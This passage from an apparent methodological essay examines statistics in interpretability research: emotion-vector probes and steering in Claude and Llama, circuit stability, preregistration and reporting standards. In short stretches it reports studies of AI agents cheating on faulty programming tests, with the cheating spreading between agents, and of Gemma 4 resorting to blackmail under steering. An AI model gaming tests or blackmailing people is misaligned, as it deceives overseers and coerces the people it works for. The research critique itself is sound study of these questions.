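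|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2,002 | 0.017 | −0.11 |
| Engaging | 1,980 | 0.015 | −0.06 |
| Self-curiosity | 1,920 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| Social | 1,795 | 0.007 | 0.94 |
| Neutral | 1,583 | 0.007 | −0.44 |
| Aversive | 1,177 | 0.005 | −0.15 |
| Misaligned | 944 | −0.004 | 0.27 |
| Unsafe | 599 | −0.011 | 0.67 |

The correlation is 0.96 across the eight category averages and 0.35 within categories. Differences between categories contribute 0.58 to the overall correlation by the decomposition formula, and differences within them contribute 0.14. These add up to 0.72 instead of 0.71 because the published scores are rounded. For "hostile", the correlation is −0.91 across categories and −0.44 within them.

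Most of the within-category relationship comes from the Social category, which combines four pleasant activities, such as being thanked, with four unpleasant ones, such as having one's competence doubted. Without the Social activities, the within-category correlations shrink to 0.10 for "blissful" and −0.25 for "hostile".

The "blissful" probe therefore separates broad kinds of activity well, but is much less useful for predicting which of two similar activities the model will prefer. The model strongly prefers being trusted with something important to working on something boring, yet the boring work has the higher "blissful" score (0.023 versus 0.009). The overall correlation also depends on extreme activities. Without the 16 misaligned and unsafe ones, it weakens to 0.49 for "blissful" and −0.51 for "hostile".

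The probe may still work within categories, despite the low figures there. Seven of the eight unsafe activities have Elo scores between 521 and 607, which leaves little variation to predict, and eight activities per category are too few for a precise estimate. A test with 50 helpful activities that differ widely in appeal would be more informative.

### How the choice of vectors affects r

The researchers chose the 35 vectors to cover the range of positive and negative correlations with preference. This is a sensible design for estimating a slope, but it can raise r, as widely spaced steering strengths can. Suppose that the slope and the scatter around the line are the same for all 171 vectors, and that the chosen vectors are more spread out on the horizontal axis by a factor of u. Then

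r among the chosen = ur/√(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation among all 171. If the chosen vectors were 1.5 times as spread out, a correlation of 0.73 among all the vectors would become 0.85 among the chosen ones. The actual value of u is not in the study, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Selection changes only which horizontal values are in the sample, so it does not change the slope of the line. This makes slopes easier to compare between studies that select their vectors differently.

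The 35 vectors also provide fewer than 35 independent tests. Many emotion words mean nearly the same thing, and steering with two nearly identical vectors is close to running the same experiment twice. *Gemotions*, a reproduction on Google's Gemma 4 31B, found a cosine similarity of 0.974 between the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" and 0.966 between those for "enraged" and "furious", where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

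Principal components give a rough idea of how many distinct directions there are among the vectors. In Claude, the first component of the 171 vectors explained 26% of their variance and the second explained 15%. If pᵢ is the share explained by component i, the effective number of directions is 1/Σpᵢ², which equals n when n components explain equal shares of the variance. The first two shares alone imply that this number is at most about 11 in Claude. In Gemma 4, the published shares at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model imply that it is at most about six.

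With 35 independent points, Fisher's interval for r = 0.85 runs from 0.72 to 0.92. With 11 points, it runs from 0.51 to 0.96. Neither interval is exact, because the researchers selected the vectors, but the wider one is probably closer to the real uncertainty.

The first component in Claude matches valence, how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues had an AI judge rate the valence of all 171 emotions, and the ratings correlated at 0.76 with each vector's correlation with preference. They concluded that valence largely accounts for the relationship between emotion vectors and preference.

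This makes the r of 0.85 among emotion vectors less surprising than it looks. Suppose the vectors differed only in valence, with pleasant emotions pointing one way along a single axis and unpleasant ones pointing the other way. Moving from one end of the axis to the other would reverse both the correlation with preference and, for moderate steering, the effect on preference. The points would then lie near a line for almost any model whose preferences respond to that axis at all. Whether the line rises or falls would be a single fact about the axis, however many emotion words the researchers tested. The real vectors differ in other ways too, so this is an extreme case.

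### What the steering adds

The steering results are nevertheless much better evidence than the probe correlations. Harmful activities differ from helpful ones in many ways, any of which could explain why the "hostile" vector is more active on activities the model rejects. Steering compares the same activities before and after a change the researchers made. The direction of the effect was also a prediction that could have turned out wrong.

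The effects were large. Because every Elo point gained is a point lost elsewhere, the 64 baseline scores average 1,500. If the scores after steering also average 1,500, a 212-point rise for the steered half means a 212-point fall for the control half, so the gap between them grows by 424 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. A steered activity that had won half its comparisons with a control activity would then win 92% of them, or 3% if steered with "hostile".

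General disruption of the model could not explain why the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors moved the scores in opposite directions at the same steering strength. It could still explain part of either effect, and the study has no comparison with random vectors of the same length to show how much.

The steered model may also have misread the activities it was choosing between. Each vector had a strength of 0.5, meaning half the average length of the hidden state. In an appendix, the researchers asked the model to describe activities while they steered it at different strengths. With the "blissful" vector at 0.3, the model called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about making someone's day brighter. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may degrade the model's perception of the activity. The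 Elo changes at 0.5 could therefore partly reflect misread options rather than a different attitude towards them. The same appendix plots the average Elo change against strength for these two vectors, and the results at lower strengths are easier to interpret.

### A reproduction with the opposite sign

Hong rebuilt the experiment from the published description because Anthropic had not released its code. He had Llama 3.1 8B write 205,200 stories, extracted 171 emotion vectors, and used the same 64 activities. The probe correlations were very similar to those in Claude. They were 0.70 for "content", which replaced "blissful" as the positive example, and −0.71 for "hostile".

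Steering, however, changed the average Elo score in the expected direction for only three of the 35 vectors, and the average changes ranged from about −5 to +1.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| r across 35 vectors | 0.85 | −0.962 |
| Average Elo change, positive example | +212 | −4.6 |
| Average Elo change, "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Slope between the two examples (Elo points per unit of correlation) | 355 | −3.8 |
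| Chance of beating an equally liked control activity, positive example | 92% | 49% |
| Same, "hostile" | 3% | 50% |

The last three rows are calculated from the published figures, and the slopes are rough because each uses only two of the 35 vectors. The slope in Llama is about a hundredth as steep as in Claude and has the opposite sign, yet r is further from zero in Llama because r does not depend on the scale of the Elo changes.

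Hong had set two criteria for the steering experiment. r had to be above 0.4 or below −0.4, and at least 25 of the 35 vectors had to have the expected sign. The result met only the first criterion, and it would have failed both if the first had required r to be above 0.4, as the original finding implies. The report argues that the stronger correlation confirms a robust causal structure and a more consistent ordering of the vectors, but this consistent ordering is the reverse of the one predicted.

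The choice of vectors matters more here than in the original. Hong steered with the 35 vectors that had the strongest correlations with preference in either direction, which left out those with weak correlations. The three most positive were "satisfied", "content" and "soothed", and the three most negative were "repulsed", "disgusted" and "revolted". This is close to comparing two clusters. If the clusters were equal in size, with average changes of −4.6 and +0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.75 within each, r would be −0.96 even if the two variables were unrelated within each cluster.

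Effects this small could also come from details of the scoring. In Hong's version of Elo, a single comparison can move an activity's score by up to 32 points, and the final scores can depend slightly on the order of the comparisons. The report does not say how much the scores vary with the order, so it is hard to know whether a 0.7-point shift is meaningful.

Hong deserves credit for reporting the failed criterion prominently. His blog post about the work, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, calls the failure the most interesting finding.

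### Safety training or the wrong layer

Hong attributes the reversed sign to safety training. On this account, steering Llama with a positive emotion such as "grateful" makes helpful activities somewhat more attractive but makes aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones much less attractive, which lowers the average. The main evidence is a comparison with an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, which had four categories of activity instead of eight. "Grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points with four categories but lowered it by 4.5 with eight, although the two "grateful" vectors were nearly the same.

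The explanation is possible, since an average can hide opposite changes in different categories. But the report gives no figures for the separate categories, and its description of the "content" results fits the explanation poorly. It says that most activities lost points, but only 12 of the 32 steered activities belong to the three categories that are supposed to fall. If most of the 32 lost points, some activities in the other categories must have fallen too.

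Hong also used the earlier version to screen several models, and chose Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was the only one in which steering worked in both directions, with ten out of ten correct signs. Because of this selection, a worse result in the larger test was to be expected.

Hong attributes the small changes to Llama's weaker preferences, citing an Elo range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. That figure compares the range of Llama's category averages (690 points) with the range of Claude's single activities (about 2,500 points). Claude's category averages span 1,400 points, about twice Llama's range. Both ratios are far smaller than the roughly 50-fold difference in the steering effects of the positive examples.

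Weak preferences should, if anything, be easier to change. The probability that the model prefers A to B depends on the difference between their scores, and it changes fastest when that difference is near zero. Adding 1 to a difference of 0.3 raises the probability from 57% to 79%, while adding 1 to a difference of 2 raises it only from 88% to 95%. The small Elo changes therefore suggest that steering hardly affected the scores.

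The choice of layer is a simpler explanation for why the correlations replicated in Llama but the steering effects did not. Hong steered at layer 21 of 32, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Sofroniew and colleagues used a layer at that depth for most of their study, but they used several middle layers for the preference experiments. They report in an appendix that the probe correlations barely changed from layer to layer, whereas steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. We would therefore expect an experiment at a later layer to reproduce only the correlations.

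Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered the same Llama model at layer 16 and got the expected sign. They had each model write about two meaningless "zones" and added a positive or negative vector only while it processed one of them. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. In five of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, more positive steering made the model favour the steered zone, even when the visible text was identical in every condition. Choosing between zones is a different task from choosing between activities, so this result does not refute Hong's explanation, but it makes a general sign reversal in Llama unlikely.

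Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Hong could publish the Elo changes by category, which the existing data should already contain. If safety training is responsible, helpful activities should gain under positive steering and unsafe ones should lose much more.
- Repeating the experiment at layer 16, or across several middle layers, would test the layer explanation. If the expected sign returned with all eight categories, the mix of activities could not be the main cause.
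- Running the full version with only the original four categories would show whether the added categories caused the change from +0.5 to −4.5.
- Comparing versions of a model before and after safety training would test the proposed cause directly.

Berg and Kaiser provide a template for the last of these. They compared four training stages of OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose developers published the intermediate versions, using the same text and steering vector for each. Steering had almost no effect on the base model's choices, and most of the effect appeared during preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model towards answers people prefer. This may complicate a test of Hong's account, because a base model may show no steering effect in either direction. An abliterated Llama would be a useful additional comparison, because it should still have preferences but no longer refuse.

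### Random vectors and held-out topics

Neither emotion study includes random vectors in its preference experiment. They would be an important control in Llama, because the line through Hong's two examples predicts a change of about −2 points for a vector with no relation to preference, which is more than 40% of the largest effect. Disturbing an activity's description may slightly lower Llama's preference for that activity, whatever vector is used.

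Berg and Kaiser found signs of this in some of their models. They built three vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, and some of these shifted choices in the same direction whether the researchers added or subtracted them. They also tested 24 random directions. When they combined the question about which zone to continue in with one about which zone to avoid, the valence vector had a larger effect than any of the random directions in all seven models.

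Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closest to the experiment that the emotion studies lack. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a pool of 6,000, estimated the strength of its preference for each task, and trained a probe to predict those estimates. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the estimates at 0.87. When they trained the probe on 13 topics and tested it on a 14th, repeating this for every topic, the correlation was 0.83. That figure still includes differences between topics, because they pooled the predictions from all the topics, but the probe can't have learned those differences from examples of the held-out topic.

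They then added the probe's direction to one task in a pair and subtracted it from the other. At a strength of only 0.06, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and about 1% when they reversed the signs. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The effect was similar for pairs of benign tasks, pairs of harmful tasks and mixed pairs, so the average did not hide a reversal in one kind of pair.

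Steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32. In the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe's correlation with preference was even higher, at 0.94, but none of the steering methods Gilg and colleagues tried had a comparable effect. A closer correlation with preference came with less control over it, both between layers and between models.

*Gemotions* steered Gemma 4 in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, but did not test preferences. The blackmail rate was 91% when the researchers subtracted the "calm" vector, 89% when they added "desperate", 86% without steering and 82% when they added "calm". The rates are in the predicted order, and *Gemotions* describes the nine-point spread as evidence of causal influence. But with 100 trials per condition, the 95% interval for the difference between the highest and lowest rates runs from about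 0 to 18 points.

The most useful data missing from both emotion studies are the Elo changes for each steered activity under each of the 35 vectors, a total of 1,120 numbers per model. With them, a reader could check whether "blissful" raises the Elo scores of helpful and unsafe activities alike, how many of the 35 averages combine changes in opposite directions, and whether steering alters preferences within a category. The same data for a few dozen random vectors would show how large an effect to expect from steering with no emotional content.

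## Reforms after the replication crisis and their uptake in interpretability

Hong reported both of the criteria he had set for his reproduction, including the one it failed. Psychologists and neuroscientists began to ask for this kind of openness in the 2010s, when they could not reproduce many of their fields' published results.

### What went wrong in psychology and neuroimaging

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). The data were real and the test was standard. The impossible result came from flexible analysis, in which researchers make choices about their data after seeing some of the results. Simmons and colleagues simulated four such choices in data with no real effect, where 5% of tests should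 be significant. On its own, picking among two outcome measures and their average raised the rate to 9.5%, adding ten participants per group after a non-significant result raised it to 7.7%, the option of controlling for gender raised it to 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three conditions raised it to 12.6%. With all four choices available, the rate was 60.7%. Four independent chances of these sizes would give only about 36%, but a researcher can combine each choice with all the others.

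The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published psychology studies. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications, and the average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. In neuroimaging, circular analysis had already inflated many correlations. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses, and no two teams analysed the scans in the same way. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, 84% of the teams confirmed one hypothesis, between 22% and 37% confirmed each of five others, and about 6% confirmed each of the remaining three. At those rates, two teams picked at random would disagree on two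 to three of the nine hypotheses on average.

### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, researchers deposit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a public registry before they collect data. Readers can then distinguish the planned tests from those chosen after seeing the results. However, preregistration does not correct a badly chosen unit of analysis. The uncertainty-probe team could preregister a test with 100,000 tokens as the units of analysis and still get a p-value that is far too small.

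The evidence that preregistration helps is mixed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites research suggesting that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Less biased analysis could explain this pattern, but so could a tendency to preregister riskier ideas. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered studies, but they did find larger samples.

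In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. This also addresses publication bias, the tendency for negative results to go unpublished. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

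If ordinary studies succeeded 44% of the time and every success were published, a published success rate of 96% would require about 97% of the failures to go unpublished or be turned into successes during analysis. The true share is probably smaller, because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies whose results the replicating researchers may have doubted. But the questions studied would have to differ greatly to explain the whole gap.

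### Disclosure, multiverse analysis and shared data

Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rules that are less restrictive than preregistration. Researchers may still analyse data however they like, but they must report when and why they stopped collecting data, every variable they measured and every condition they ran. They must also report the results without any exclusions or control variables. Reporting the Beatles experiment under these rules reveals a third song that the first version left out and repeated checks of the results during data collection. Without the adjustment for the age of each student's father, p rises from 0.040 to 0.33. Disclosure can expose a false result in this way, but disclosure depends on researchers remembering and admitting everything they tried.

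In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and report all the results, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a particular choice. Vaccaro did this for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 versions of an experiment on language models, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models with similar results and presented them as a robustness check. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in the effect, because the versions differed in the questions and the size of the anchor as well as in technical settings such as the treatment of outliers.

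*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that the method assumes all versions of the analysis are correct. That assumption can fail badly for correlations. The earlier table, in which the same 10,000 items gave values of r from 0.10 to 0.97 depending on the number of bins, is a small multiverse. The average of its six correlations is 0.66, which doesn't answer a useful question. Researchers first have to decide whether they want to know about single items or averages.

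The amount of disagreement also varies between fields and questions. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams and individuals analysed recordings of brain activity made with near-infrared light. At least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people.

Shared data let other people catch errors that the original researchers missed. Sofroniew and colleagues published the scores of all 64 activities in their emotion study, so a reader can calculate that the "blissful" correlation of 0.71 falls to 0.35 within categories. Most evidence that sharing helps consists of cases like this one. But shared data and code can't show which analyses the researchers tried and abandoned, so Vaccaro distinguishes being able to reproduce a result from having reason to believe it.

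The evidence for combining these practices weakened in September 2024, when *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*. The paper, published by Protzko and colleagues in 2023, had reported that four laboratories using preregistration, large samples and open methods achieved a replication rate of 86%. The editors were concerned, among other things, that the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the paper's central claim, although the article said they had, and that they had chosen outcome measures with knowledge of the data.

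The retraction does not show that the practices are useless. Even if the study's results are accepted, it could not have shown how much the practices helped, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working without them.

### What transfers to interpretability

Replication takes much less work in interpretability than in psychology. The Open Science Collaboration needed 270 contributors and about three years for its 100 replications. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tested 36 models on a laptop. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models, with nine training runs at each of four sizes. Trott examined each run at 16 points during training. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made in training.

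Trott looked for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that attend mainly to the preceding token. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every run, but their position in the network varied much more. A researcher with a single run could not have known that the timing would generalise better than the location. Such a test is possible only because Pythia's developers released extra runs, while most developers release only one.

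Interpretability researchers can also build controls that neuroscientists don't have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that they can intervene on any part of a network and compare the network with a version in which they have randomised one block of layers or rotated the hidden states in a random direction. Several of these controls take no more compute than running the model once on each prompt.

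Vaccaro quotes an argument by the economist John Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little point when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. She replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and nobody will see the failures. Both sides are partly right. A fresh set of prompts removes the bias from choosing the best of 30 layers, as long as the team chooses the layer before testing on those prompts. But if the team keeps drawing fresh sets until one gives p < 0.05, it has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts even when no relationship exists.

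Outsiders cannot run the most useful checks on closed models. They cannot read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so when Hong's steering results in Llama differed from those in Claude, he could not tell whether the model or his reconstruction of the method caused the difference. Experiments that need only a model's text output are easier to repeat, but Vaccaro warns that providers may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so she recommends saving every input and output.

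### How stable are discovered circuits?

A circuit is a small set of connections inside a network that researchers believe produces a behaviour. To find one, they typically replace the signal along each connection with the signal from an altered prompt and measure how much the output changes. They average this effect over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. Circuits therefore result from averaging and selection, much like the correlations in earlier sections.

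In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the data change. They studied three standard language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. For each combination of task and model, they resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and searched for a circuit in each resample. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either.

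| Source of new prompts | Average Jaccard index | Shared connections if circuits are equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 72% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% |
| Paraphrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.799 | 89% |

The last column is calculated from the index J as 2J/(1 + J). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and the average is well below that. The average may understate stability, though, because resampling is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset, and actual new datasets changed the circuits much less.

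Analysis settings made a larger difference. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. In a task about completing a range of years, the lowest overlap was 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so they shared three. In a task about choosing the right name, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six connections that shared one.

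These figures are less alarming for two reasons. First, a circuit with 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.36 with one of 28, so part of the disagreement is about how many connections to keep. Second, the circuits for the name task gave the same output as the full model on only 18% to 31% of prompts, so the searches failed to explain the behaviour and it matters little that they returned different circuits.

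The third task, subject-verb agreement, shows the opposite risk, that a stable circuit can be a poor explanation. The seven circuits overlapped with the typical one by 0.53 or more, yet they matched the full model on only about a quarter of the prompts. Raters can likewise be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. The study covers only small models and one family of search methods, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

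### An audit of ten mechanistic papers

Even a stable circuit that reproduces a behaviour might not be the one the model normally uses. Replacing a signal, for instance, can activate a usually idle route through the network. Researchers who claim to have found the cause must assume this did not happen. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions and usually state them openly. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should do the same, and they checked ten papers from 2023 and 2024.

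| What the audit looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section stating the assumptions, or some discussion of them | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A performance score used in place of the assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, to cover several methods, and one person did the coding. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no dedicated section would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one. The first row also depends on a strict standard, since six of the papers discussed some of their assumptions.

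An extension of the audit to 30 papers again found no dedicated section. This adds little, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract rarely reveals what sections a paper contains. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.26). The audit shows that several influential papers made causal claims without stating what those claims required, but not how common this is.

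### Preregistered experiments on AI systems

*Reproducibility* (2025) recommends preregistration and says that AI conferences and journals did not require it in 2025. Some researchers have adopted it anyway, but their safeguards differ greatly.

The strictest example here is *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of what neural networks learn about the physics of fluids. The researchers wrote three preregistrations and opened each held-out test set only once. In the second and third parts of the study, the software kept the test data locked unless the preregistration was on file and unaltered. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, has a public ledger that lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers named seven results in advance that would count decisively against them, and two of these occurred.

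*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) used a weaker form of preregistration. Its researchers froze their plan in a private repository and published a digital fingerprint of the file, which lets readers check that a copy is unaltered. The fingerprint does not prove when they wrote the plan, and they acknowledge that no independent party recorded the time.

The largest example is Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating among AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only forbidden code could pass every test. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome, comparisons, analysis code and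 a range for each predicted result. The plans are in the project's own repository, and Vaid intends to release them with the published article. Until then, readers cannot check that the plans were written before the experiments were run.

Even when a study is preregistered, its sample size depends on what counts as an observation. Vaid reports 20,111 agents but counts the same agent once for each round of an experiment. Counting each agent only once in the two largest multi-round experiments reduces the total to about 12,400. Most experiments used 14 programming problems, with six agents per problem in each condition. The main tests compare agents working on the same problem, which is good practice, but 14 problems is still a small sample of programming tasks.

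In the experiment on large networks, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let the agents see their neighbours' work. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On the other, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. The published counts imply that eight networks worked on the first problem and four on the second. Despite its thousands of agents, the experiment therefore provides only two observations of how the spread of cheating depends on the problem, and they differ. Vaid reports the null result, but only in a single sentence.

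### The case for lighter procedures

Some researchers worry that formal requirements would slow interpretability down while most of its work is still exploratory. Trott describes the field as arguably "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on basics such as what counts as an explanation. A detailed plan helps little when researchers do not yet know what to measure. Vaccaro accepts that some of the most important findings about AI models came from unplanned exploration. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall but reported that it could lengthen projects and add stress.

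Lin and Liu discuss two further objections. One is that interpretability is closer to engineering than to causal science, so a method that works needs no explanation of why it works. The other is that required sections turn into boilerplate. The second is harder to answer, because a paper can list standard assumptions without testing any of them. The retracted replication study had a similar problem, because its inaccurate claim to have preregistered its analyses reassured readers.

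The engineering argument works only if researchers measure usefulness properly. A steering vector that reduces harmful answers may do no better than a random vector of the same length, so researchers need to test random vectors as a control, whether or not they care about the mechanism.

Most advocates of reform don't ask researchers to plan exploratory work in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Vaccaro asks only that researchers label it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows that such labelling need not prevent unexpected findings. The researchers preregistered an extension from 40 neurons to 400 and separately listed the analyses they had not planned. One unplanned finding was that training and test data overlapped in delphi, an existing interpretability tool. They noticed this while reproducing how delphi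 selects examples.

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a lightweight preregistration template for predictive models. The template fixes the question, variables, data, metrics and baselines before anyone uses the test set.

The uncertainty-probe team could search all 30 layers using its five subjects, then write down one layer, one prompt format and one grading method, and test them once on 20 new subjects. The earlier search would then no longer raise the risk of a false positive. If the true correlation among subject averages were 0.6, the test would detect it about 80% of the time. With 200 questions per subject, the test would require 4,000 answers of 100 tokens each, which a small open model can generate on one graphics processor in less than a day.

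## What a report of a correlation should contain

After testing its chosen layer on new subjects, the uncertainty-probe team has to decide which numbers to publish. Interpretability researchers have no agreed standard for this. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, calls for established reporting practices and criticises hand-picked examples and missing baselines. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none currently meets all three standards.

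### Existing proposals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the most detailed proposal, a reporting pipeline. Researchers first declare the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the kind of explanation they will accept, such as a probe or a circuit, and how they will score its errors. They then report the best explanation's remaining error and uncertainty, test it against explicit nulls such as randomised networks, and state the scope of the claim. If several explanations fit equally well, they report all of them. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network in which two units each copy the input, and the output is on whenever either unit is on. A circuit containing either unit alone reproduces the behaviour, so presenting one of them as the circuit would be arbitrary.

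*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers principles rather than a list of what a report should contain. Every result depends on how researchers measured it. Whether the explanation lies in single neurons, features, circuits or whole populations is a hypothesis to test. Information that a probe can read may play no part in the model's computation, and a component that affects behaviour may have any of several roles. In the paper's example of this last point, silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately impairs its song, but a finch with permanent damage to that region recovers, so the immediate effect partly reflects disruption elsewhere in the brain.

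The psychologist who invented the school-lunch example recommends collecting more data whenever a p-value falls between 0.01 and 0.05, checking Pearson correlations against Spearman ones, reducing related measurements to one value per independent unit, and rerunning any unusual analysis on shuffled labels.

All three proposals require researchers to say what a striking number is evidence for and to rule out less interesting explanations for it, but they offer little help with aggregation. A correlation among five averages would pass the pipeline as long as it came with an interval and a null. The pipeline is meant to prevent several failures, including a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. That would cover an aggregation artifact, but the paper does not discuss averages. Hu and colleagues' principle about levels concerns parts of a network. The same reasoning applies to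 points on a plot, since researchers can test their choice of unit by repeating the analysis one level down. The psychologist draws no reporting rule from his school-lunch example, and he usually handles related measurements by averaging them.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from outside interpretability, recommends that researchers explain how they aggregated their scores, break results down by relevant features and publish the result for every test item. It cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but had an error rate of 34.5% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin. The paper's advice is about average scores, but a correlation between averages can hide similar differences.

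*The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) lists what a report of an animal experiment should contain, including the experimental unit, such as an animal, a litter or a cage, and the exact number of units in each analysis. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) provides a six-step protocol for steering experiments and names the error that each step catches. One step sets the strength of every vector using only neutral prompts, which stops researchers from tuning the strength until they get the behaviour they want.

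### Ten items

The standard below combines these proposals with requirements that follow from the arithmetic of averaging. Parts marked "Synthesis" do not appear in this form in any of the sources.

| Item | Error it catches | Cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each point represents, and the count at every level | Presenting the number of measurements as the sample size | A sentence | Percie du Sert and colleagues; synthesis for the full set of levels |
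| Item-level and within-group correlations beside the group-level one | Reading a pattern among averages as a pattern among single cases | Minutes, if the item data still exist | Synthesis |
| A plot of the items | Missing outliers, clusters, sudden jumps and opposite trends | One figure | Synthesis |
| An exact p-value, or an interval from resampling the highest level | Treating related measurements as independent | Minutes of computing | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* for uncertainty; synthesis for the level |
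| The rule for bins and exclusions, with results under other rules | Relying on a correlation that depends on the bin edges | A few repeats of the analysis | Burnell and colleagues for the rule; synthesis for the repeats |
| Slope, sign and effect in natural units | Mistaking a tiny or reversed effect for a strong one | A sentence | Percie du Sert and colleagues; Luo and colleagues for the sign |
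| The number of layers, metrics and vectors tried | Reporting the luckiest of many results | A log kept from the start | Simmons and colleagues, adapted |
| Random directions or randomised networks | Crediting a concept with what any disturbance or untrained network would produce | Often several times the original computing | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Luo and colleagues |
| Data for each item | Mistakes that only other people will notice | A file, and sometimes work to remove sensitive text | Burnell and colleagues |
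| A sentence limiting the claim to its level | Extending a result to single cases, causes or other models | A sentence | Lin and Liu for causes; synthesis for the level |

### Five steering strengths

The team's third claim was that the direction behind its probe causes hedging. In an invented follow-up, the team steers the model along that direction at strengths from 1 to 5 while the model answers the 200 arithmetic questions. The average hedging ratings are 22, 23, 25, 28 and 32, and the draft abstract reads:

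> Steering along the uncertainty direction perfectly controls hedging (ρ = 1.0 across five steering strengths).

The item-level numbers below are also invented.

| | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Slope per unit of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 17 | 12 | 9 | 30 | 41 | 44 | 9.6 |
| Question 58 | 31 | 22 | 35 | 24 | 33 | 0.6 |
| Question 143 | 27 | 41 | 20 | 24 | 18 | −3.5 |
| Average of all 200 | 22 | 23 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 2.5 |

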